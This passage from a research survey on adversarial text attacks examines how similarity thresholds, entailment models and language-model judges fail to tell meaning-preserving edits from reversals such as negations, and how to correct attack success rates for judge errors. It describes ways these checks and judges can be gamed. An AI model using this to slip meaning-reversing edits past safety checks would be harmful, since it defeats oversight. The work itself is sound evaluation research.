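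The InCrediblAE competition shows the same problem in adversarial text. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the winning team tried one attack after another and raised its BODEGA score against a BERT fact-checking classifier from 0.54 to 0.80. The attack programs favoured word changes with high automatic scores, and the team favoured programs with high automatic scores. When the team read a sample of its changes, about half had added false information, such as "professional maid" for "professional athlete". About a quarter were negations, such as changing "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

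### Second-order adversarial examples

When the similarity limit is a neural network, an attack can appear to succeed because either the classifier or the similarity model made a mistake. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls an altered text a first-order adversarial example if it fools the classifier and keeps the original meaning. A second-order example fools the similarity model, whatever the classifier does. One example changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The entailment classifier correctly changed its answer, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would have recorded a success.

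Morris compares similarity models by running two attacks at each threshold ε. The first swaps words for WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier while keeping the similarity score at or above ε. The second tries to fool the similarity model itself by swapping at least three words for antonyms while keeping the score at or above ε. Both attacks reject replacements to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original words. The constraint robustness curve plots the first attack's successes against the second's as ε varies. With a good similarity model, the first attack often succeeds at thresholds where the second mostly fails.

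The summary figure is the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, or ACCS:

ACCS = area under the curve / (highest first-order success rate × highest second-order success rate).

ACCS divides the area by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates, because both attacks fail on some texts even with no similarity limit. In Morris's toy example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so ACCS is 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A higher ACCS means a better limit.

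Morris sampled 100 texts from each of three datasets and attacked three classifiers per dataset. The next table gives the average ACCS for each dataset. It also gives the AUC for three tests that did not use a search. The AUC is the chance that a random good pair scores above a random bad one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Test | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| ACCS, SNLI (entailment) | 0.71 | 0.58 |
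| ACCS, SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ACCS, MR (film reviews) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| AUC, pairs of questions from Quora | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| AUC, PAWS (pairs with nearly the same words) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| AUC, SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The sentence encoder had a higher ACCS than BERTScore for all nine classifiers, although for one it led by only 0.383 to 0.382. BERTScore did better on the two fixed tests that most resemble an attack's output, so a designer who relied on those tests would have picked the weaker limit. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and the encoder is better at larger ones.

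Morris also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones, and took this to suggest that most reported adversarial examples may be genuine. The comparison can't show this, because the second attack needs three words with antonyms that fit the sentence, while an ordinary attack can ruin the meaning with one badly chosen word. The count of first-order examples also assumes that swapping in a WordNet synonym preserves meaning, since nobody read the results of the first attack.

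### Synonyms in the wrong sense

The words that attacks substitute often don't have the meaning the sentence requires. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS, an attack based on WordNet, had swapped in news stories. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 4% were other forms of the same word. Another 75% were synonyms of some other sense, as when a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood now "analyzed his lineage". A program guessed each word's sense, so some of this 75% may be acceptable. For TextFooler, whose candidates are mostly unrelated words, fewer than 1% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense.

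Chiang and Lee then tested whether the usual limits could remove the bad replacements. For word similarity, they measured how well the cosine between counter-fitted vectors separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. They scored this by the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Bad replacement | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
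|---|---|
| Another form of the same word | 0.43 |
| Synonym in the wrong sense | 0.63 |
| Random common word | 0.90 |
| Random rare word | 0.92 |
| Antonym | 0.98 |

The vectors exclude antonyms, as intended, but do little to exclude words that match the wrong sense of the original. They also put "voted" closer to "vote" than a true synonym usually is.

Sentence similarity did worse on antonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each story and scored the result with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about as high as those for the right sense. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity was roughly 0.80 or more. CLARE's threshold is 0.7, so it would accept the average text with random words in it. They do not report what share of bad swaps a given threshold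 catches, but the scores for good and bad swaps overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. A larger, newer encoder had the same problem. Two small models trained on human similarity ratings were better at telling antonyms from synonyms.

The grammar checker LanguageTool missed most of the wrong verb forms in the researchers' test and found no errors in "IBM to hires even more new workers".

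### Why "not" barely moves a sentence vector

Negation is the extreme case of a small edit with a large effect. Suppose an encoder simply averages word vectors of length 1, and the average for a ten-word sentence has length 0.5. The ten vectors then add up to a vector of length 5. If the vector for "not" is at right angles to that sum, adding it gives a cosine similarity of

5 / √(5² + 1²) = 0.98.

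For a 30-word sentence the result is 0.998.

Modern encoders can do better than this if they are trained suitably, because "not" can change the vectors of all the words around it. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 encoders on sentences that differed by about one word. Encoders trained only to match questions with answers were insensitive to negation, probably because a sentence and its negation can both answer the same question. Most of those trained on paraphrase collections that included entailment data were very sensitive to it, because negated sentences count as contradictions in that data. Encoders trained on every available kind of pair were also insensitive. Entailment data made up only 0.24% of their 1.17 billion training pairs, and most of these encoders scored a negated sentence as closer to the original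 than a sentence with one word replaced by a synonym.

Sentence length still matters for recent encoders. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses the example of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Negating the sentence gives a higher cosine similarity to the original (0.98) than changing the phrase to "may very well be available" (0.96).

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested general-purpose encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders scored the first sentence as closer to its own negation than to the second sentence, and the ninth gave a tie. Across the dataset, when people had rated a pair between 0.6 and 0.8, the encoders scored a sentence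 as closer to its negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. When people had rated the pair above 0.8, the encoders scored the partner as closer in 77% of cases.

The vectors do seem to encode negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, found that "not" shifts the vectors of different concepts in a fairly consistent direction. Cosine similarity gives that direction no special weight.

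### Wording as a confounder

Cao's comparison varies word overlap as well as meaning. The polar bear paraphrase shares five of the ten distinct words in the pair, while inserting "not" leaves seven of eight shared. The encoders may be responding to the number of changed words rather than to the negation.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effects of edit size and meaning in an audit of software that uses cosine thresholds to decide whether a text still means the same thing. The first comparison used 20 sentences and nine encoder configurations. In all 180 cases, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its vector less than restating it faithfully did, with restatements moving it between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far. But the reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and the restatements about 6%. People naturally reverse an instruction by changing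 a word or two and restate it by writing a new sentence, so edit size and meaning are confounded in any collection written in the ordinary way.

Frias therefore built sets with four versions of each sentence. Two reversed its meaning and two preserved it, and in each pair one version kept most of the words and the other changed most of them. With edit size matched, reversals moved the vector more than faithful versions did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same 20 sentences and the nine configurations come from only seven models. Also, one person labelled the pairs. Still, the result undermines the claim that encoders cannot represent a reversal at all, although a reversal usually moves the vector less than a change of wording does.

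### Whether one cut-off can work

When reversals and paraphrases were matched at high word overlap, the two best encoders separated them with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. But the best cut-off for pairs with many shared words differed from the best one for pairs with few by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale, so any single cut-off is a compromise. Frias tried five thresholds found in real software or vendors' advice, from 0.30 to 0.95, and averaged the share of good pairs and the share of bad pairs judged correctly. The median was 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%, and no combination of encoder, task and threshold exceeded 70%.

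One deployed program that Frias audited had a similarity threshold of 0.60 and caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction. The lowest similarity among them was 0.83. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction for patients with chest tightness scored 0.96. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, since even the best threshold chosen on the test data itself was right only 58% of the time by the same measure.

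Similarity limits should work somewhat better against attacks that swap a few words than those figures suggest. All the candidates in such an attack share most of their words with the original, so a threshold calibrated on them doesn't also need to handle complete restatements. A threshold for attacks that both swap words and paraphrase does need to handle both. Even an AUC of 0.90 means that a random reversal outscores a random paraphrase one time in ten, which leaves many high-scoring reversals for an attack's search to find.

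### Remedies and their costs

Designers can try to fix the score. Cao gave more weight to the parts of the vector that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. This raised accuracy at picking the paraphrase over the negation from 77% to 82% and lowered correlation with human ratings by about one point. On a harder test that mixes negation with antonyms, the same weights raised accuracy only from 59% to 61%, but learning new weights from 200 of the test's examples raised it to 74%. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial errors in numbers and names, but it still chose more wrong numbers and names than a human translator would.

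Requiring a text to pass several measures helps if their mistakes differ. Two independent metrics that each wrongly accept 1% of bad texts would together accept 0.01%. In the earlier example, the expected number of bad texts would fall from ten to 0.1. But if half the texts that fool the first metric also fool the second, five remain. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) suggests that such overlap is common. Translations picked by one neural metric also scored well on other neural metrics, but scored worse than ordinary translations on word-overlap measures. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found that language-model judges also favoured the translations they had helped to select. A sentence encoder combined with a different kind of measure is therefore a stronger test than two sentence encoders. Adding measures also rejects more good texts. If two independent metrics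 each reject 20% of good texts, together they reject 36%.

One such measure is an entailment model, which can check that each text implies the other. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested whether metrics scored a paraphrase in different words above a near-copy with an error, such as a negation or a wrong number. On errors of meaning, entailment models ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 27% to 80% for standard metrics. However, they were mostly near chance on errors of fluency, and their correlation with human ratings of single translations was about 0.45, against 0.62 for BERTScore. Giving entailment 20% to 30% of the weight in a combined score improved both error detection and agreement with human ratings. For a limit, separate thresholds would be safer than a weighted sum. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP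 Pipelines* (2026), for example, requires a rewrite to pass a similarity threshold, a yes-or-no check that its core assertion is unchanged, and a check that it is coherent.

A search can also exploit errors in entailment models, as TextFooler's high success on SNLI and MNLI suggests. In Frias's audit, an entailment model had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of instructions but 0.53 on a set written separately. The second set was small, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. A rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap also fell, from 75% to 53% by the audit's measure of accuracy. Either remedy would have appeared to work if tested only on the first set.

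Explicit rules are easier to check. A program can reject any text whose numbers differ from the original's, or, as Tonni and colleagues did, any change to a name. But these rules also raise false alarms. Amrhein and Sennrich's number check wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for instance when "3 pm" became "15:00" or "15" became "fifteen". Their name check was much less reliable, matching people's names only 74% to 78% of the time even between two human translations of the same text. Spelling differences matter less when an attack edits a text without translating it, but the program still has to recognise names.

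A ban on adding or removing "not" would have stopped the false claim about the *Grease* soundtrack. But it would also reject replacing "legal" with "not illegal", though the meaning is the same, and accept replacing "withhold" with "administer", which reverses the meaning without changing a negation, number or name. In the deployed program that Frias audited, cosine similarity did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on changed quantities. A rule about numbers covers most changed quantities, but weakened obligations would need a separate word list.

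## Language models as judges of preserved meaning

A word list catches "must" changed to "should" only if someone included that pair. A large language model can instead compare the original and altered texts and assess whether they mean the same thing. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. They can use it as a constraint during an attack's search, or as a final check on texts that passed a metric that takes less compute.

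The number of candidates an attack generates often determines whether it uses the judge throughout the search or only at the end. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, the attacks that replace single tokens generate thousands of candidates, so they use the judge only at the end. One attack that rewrites whole questions tries at most about 50 versions, so it can use the judge to check each one. A version the judge rejects loses so many points that the attack is very unlikely to keep it.

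### Prompt, scale and cutoff

The hallucination study uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether two questions are equivalent, with a prompt instructing it to imagine being an expert in the field. Each question must entail the other, the new one must not leave out key information, and both must have the same correct answer. Related questions that ask for different details fail, such as one about percentage shares and one about ratios. The judge answers true or false and adds a brief explanation. The researchers set its temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable next token, which means its verdicts should hardly vary from run to run.

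A true-or-false answer needs no numerical cutoff, but the wording of the criteria determines how strict the limit is. In this prompt, the criteria conflict. Mutual entailment rules out new information, while another criterion allows it if it is "important to the question and non-contradictory". One published attack changed "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The second question adds a condition. Another changed the "total number of shares" to the "total number per share", which is either meaningless or a different quantity.

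The prompt also asks for the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes second can't affect the verdict. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of automatic scores for generated text, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that models' ratings come closer to human ones when the prompt asks for reasons. Putting the reasons first might help. They also warn that two prompts about the same quality can produce different scores, so a validation applies only to the model and prompt tested.

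Other judges give a number, such as the 1-to-10 similarity scores in *From Insight to Exploit*, and the designer picks the cutoff. When the researchers read the rewrites, they found that Llama-3-70B had given high scores to many texts that kept only fragments of the original. It also gave high scores to some rewrites of false news statements that contained invented scenarios. Raising the cutoff doesn't help if the judge scores such texts as highly as good ones. Prompting the judge to check entailment in both directions at least addresses the fragments, since the full message implies the fragment but not the reverse.

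### Cohen's kappa

To validate their judge, the researchers in the hallucination study drew 150 random examples from different models, attacks and datasets. Two annotators applied the judge's own criteria to them. The researchers then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each side accepted texts at its usual rate but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

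The middle column of the next table compares the judge with the first annotator. These counts don't appear in the study, but they reproduce its published figures. The last column uses invented counts to show what happens when nearly all the texts fall in one class.

| | Judge and first annotator | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 66 | 123 |
| Only the judge accepts | 15 | 12 |
| Only the person accepts | 9 | 12 |
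| Both reject | 60 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

In the middle column, the judge accepts 54% of the texts and the annotator 50%, so chance agreement is 0.54 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. In the invented example, the judge and the annotator each accept 90% of the texts. Two people who accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. This leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so kappa falls to 0.11 even though the observed agreement is the same.

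Whether that low kappa matters depends on what the judge is used for. In the invented example, the person accepts 91% of the texts that the judge accepts, compared with 81% in the real one. But the invented judge rejects only 3 of the 15 texts that the person rejects (20%), while the real judge rejected 60 of 75 (80%). The invented judge would be adequate for estimating how many of these particular texts are good. It would be a poor constraint on an attack, because the attack could produce many more bad texts and most of them would pass.

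The judge's agreement with the second annotator was slightly lower, at a kappa of 0.639. The two annotators agreed with each other at 0.634, about as well as the judge agreed with each of them. With 150 examples, a kappa of 0.68 has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so the three values are statistically indistinguishable.

This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for one more annotator on a mixed sample, but weaker evidence that it can do so for any one attack. The study covers seven attack methods, so an even split would give each about 21 examples. A separate check would be especially useful for the attack that uses an equivalence judge throughout its search, because [a search tends to select examples that the metric scores wrongly](#).

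### GPT-4o and human readers

A language model judge can also check validity by labelling the altered text as a human reader would. *LBA* uses both GPT-4o and human readers to compare its own attack on BERT with four others that also use only the classifier's output label. GPT-4o labelled the texts from each attack that fooled BERT. Ten volunteers labelled 50 texts per attack from each of two film review datasets, MR (short reviews) and IMDB (long reviews). The table shows how often GPT-4o and the volunteers gave the original label.

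| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, people | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The human and model averages are close, differing by at most 4.2 points. Humans and models both rank LBA first and HLA last on both datasets. About a third of the altered MR reviews no longer get their original label from either. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered MR reviews correctly, so its own mistakes explain only part of the drop.

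The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different texts. The attacks could make 100 queries instead of 50 when preparing the MR texts for the volunteers, and more queries generally let them change fewer words. HQA-Attack, for example, changed 25% of the words with the smaller budget and 16% with the larger. The volunteers therefore probably had the easier task.

Similar averages also don't show agreement on individual texts. If GPT-4o and a volunteer each independently gave the original label to 66% of the same reviews, they would agree on 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of them, and kappa would be zero. A good average is therefore enough for estimating an attack's overall validity, but not for a constraint, which has to be right about each text.

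GPT-4o was also one of the models under attack in *LBA*, and the attacks fooled it on 72% of the MR reviews attempted. When a GPT-4o judge gives an altered text a new label, the text's sentiment may have changed, or the judge may have made the kind of mistake the attack was built to cause.

GPT-4o also said whether it fully understood each text. It gave 87% of LBA's altered news stories their original topic but claimed to understand only 16% of them fully. A reader can recognise a sports story without being able to follow it, so a judge of labels can't replace a judge of meaning. (The study gives no figure for how many unaltered stories GPT-4o would claim to understand.)

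### Ruling out near-copies

A judge that answers "same meaning" whenever two texts look alike will score well on edits that change very little. Tran (2026) guards against this in *perturber* by reporting edit distance alongside the judge's verdict. The service makes one small alteration at a time, such as a typo, a synonym or a change of layout, so that researchers can test how ordinary variation in wording affects models. It offers 68 alterations in 11 families.

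Llama-3.3-70B judged whether the texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning. It found the same meaning in an average of 67% of cases for alterations meant to preserve it, and in 15% for control alterations that change the content. The median edit distance, as a share of text length, was 0.13 for character edits and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the judge was not simply approving copies.

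Tran chose edit distance because it correlates less strongly with the judge's verdict than the cosine similarity of embeddings does. The rank correlations were −0.37 and 0.57, respectively.

However, edit distance measures only how many characters changed, so twenty added line breaks count as much as twenty changed letters. The judge gave perfect scores to the families of edits that change formatting, add padding or convert between equivalent forms, such as straight and curly quotation marks. Those scores are little evidence of whether it can detect a changed fact.

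The judge gave a doubtful verdict in one published example, marking "What is the capital of France" as the same as a rewrite that begins "Why did the capital of France". The table cuts off the rest of the rewrite, but a question that begins with "why" probably doesn't ask for the name of a city. The 313 pairs come from only six original texts, and the paper reports no human check of the judge. Tran presents the results as showing that the method works, not as a validated ranking of the alterations.

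### High correlation and easy manipulation

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether judges that agree with people also resist attempts to raise the scores they give. The judges rated peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions against a reference text, which is a different task from judging preserved meaning but tests the same weakness.

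They measured correlation with human ratings on four datasets. They then ran 30 manipulation tests, in which they changed texts without adding relevant information, for example by rephrasing them, adding empty sentences or making every claim sound stronger. A metric failed a test if its average score rose significantly. In another 37 tests they damaged the texts, for example by deleting every other sentence, and a metric failed if its score did not fall significantly.

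| Metric | Correlation with people | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 | Damage tests failed, of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 26 | 10 |
| Claim-by-claim check | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

All four judges correlated better with human judgements on every dataset than BERTScore and two word-overlap scores did. Anyone choosing a metric by correlation would have picked a judge, even though every judge failed most of the manipulation tests.

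A statistically significant rise can still be small. When the researchers rephrased conference reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Some rises may also be deserved, since a clearer review is arguably better. But a judge of preserved meaning should ignore polish, so clearer writing wouldn't justify a higher score.

The claim-by-claim check in the last row uses Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that failed 20 tests as a direct judge. The method splits the reference into single claims and checks whether the text supports each one. It then subtracts the support that the text gives to claims from unrelated references, so vague sentences that fit any reference don't raise the score. How researchers question a model can therefore matter as much as which model they use. Part of the check's perfect record could come from noise, since a noisy score is less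 likely to show a significant rise. But the check also failed the fewest damage tests, which would not happen if its score were only noisy.

The same idea could work for adversarial text, though the study did not test this use. A judge could check each claim in the original against the altered version, then check the altered version's claims against the original to catch additions. A changed year or a dropped "not" would then count as one failed claim out of a few, rather than a small difference in a long text.

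### Correcting a success rate

Researchers can adjust a reported success rate for a judge's mistakes by multiplying it by an estimate of the judge's precision. Precision is the share of the texts the judge accepts that people also accept. For the first annotator in the kappa table, it is 66 / 81, or 81.5%. The valid success rate in the reader surveys is calculated in the same way.

Suppose an attack alters 200 texts, and on 120 of them it fools the classifier with a version that the judge accepts. The reported success rate is 60%. If people accept 80% of those versions, 96 successes remain and the corrected rate is 48%.

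*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies this correction in an audit of judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful. The same arithmetic applies to judges of preserved meaning, but the audit's error rates don't, because the task is different. The audit uses 6,642 human labels, the sum of two batches of 2,370 and 4,272, although one passage gives the total as 6,442. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

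One judge had already flagged all the labelled outputs as harmful, so the share that people also found harmful is that judge's precision. In the paper, this share is 78%, but the count is 1,437, which is 22% of the total. The count is more likely to be right, because according to the paper the number of outputs falls with each step up its five-point scale of harm, and the top three steps count as harmful. If so, those three steps can't hold more than 60% of the outputs.

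Four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on a balanced subset of these outputs. The first judge had already removed most of the obvious refusals, which made the test hard, so the result doesn't mean that judges are near chance on ordinary outputs. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, since they tended to make the same mistakes. One judge was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% when the other three were all wrong.

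### What the correction leaves out

Multiplying by precision removes false successes but doesn't restore real ones that the judge rejected. Suppose that in the example with 200 texts, the judge wrongly rejected good versions of another 10. The true number of successes is then 106, or 53%, instead of 48%. To include them, researchers also need the judge's recall, the share of good texts that it accepts:

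true success rate = reported success rate × precision / recall.

Here recall is 96 / 106, or 0.906, so the adjusted figure is 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.906, or 53%. The audit could not make this adjustment because its annotators labelled only outputs that the first judge had flagged. Labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Rejected texts are more informative when the judge is assessing meaning. In the hallucination study, for example, the first annotator accepted 9 of the 69 texts (13%) that the judge had rejected.

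Precision also changes with the attack, even if the judge doesn't. Take a judge that accepts 88% of good texts and 20% of bad ones, as in the middle column of the kappa table. If only 10% of an attack's texts preserve the meaning, the judge's precision is

(0.10 × 0.88) / (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 33%.

If 80% of an attack's texts preserve the meaning, the judge's precision is 95%, and a reported success rate of 60% would be corrected to 57%. For another attack with the same reported rate, on which the judge's precision is only about 33%, the corrected rate would be 20%. Using the precision of 81.5% from a mixed sample would give both attacks a corrected rate of 49% and hide this difference.

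The hallucination study does not correct its success rates for the judge's mistakes. A success requires the judge to classify the altered question as equivalent to the original and the answer as unfaithful to the document. The judge's precision on these two tasks was 81.5% and 75.0% by the first annotator's ratings, and 89.3% and 86.8% by the second's. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, correcting for them lowers the 70% success rate against GPT-5-mini on documents with false facts to 43% or 54%, depending on the annotator, which would still be a serious weakness. But those precisions come from a mixed sample, and the mistakes may well be correlated, since a question that has changed its meaning should get a different answer.

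### How many labels a correction needs

To estimate precision, people have to label a random sample of the texts that the judge accepted. For a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the number of labels is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the precision. The table gives the number for a margin of five percentage points. The last column applies when an attack has only 100 successes and researchers want the precision for those texts alone.

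| Precision | Labels needed | Labels needed out of 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 80 |
| 80% | 246 | 72 |
| 90% | 139 | 59 |

Researchers who don't know the precision beforehand should plan for 385 examples, or label a small batch first and use the result to set the sample size. Each attack needs its own sample because precision differs between attacks. In the hallucination study, the judge accepted about 81 of the 150 examples, which gives a margin of error of about 8.5 points for all attacks combined.

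The audit had at least 105 labels for each pairing of an attack with a model, which gives a margin of error of up to 9.6 points. Reducing that to five points for all 20 pairings could take 7,700 labels, or 385 for each, about 1,000 more in total than the audit collected. The real margins are probably wider, because the formula for the margin assumes independent texts. Many of the outputs answer the same 100 requests, and a judge that mislabels one answer is likely to mislabel similar ones. It's therefore better to label one altered version of each of 385 originals than several versions of fewer originals.

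Settling differences between annotators would take more annotators or clearer instructions, rather than more texts. In the hallucination study, the first annotator accepted 50% of the examples and the second about 61%, which is largely why their estimates of the judge's precision differ by almost eight points.
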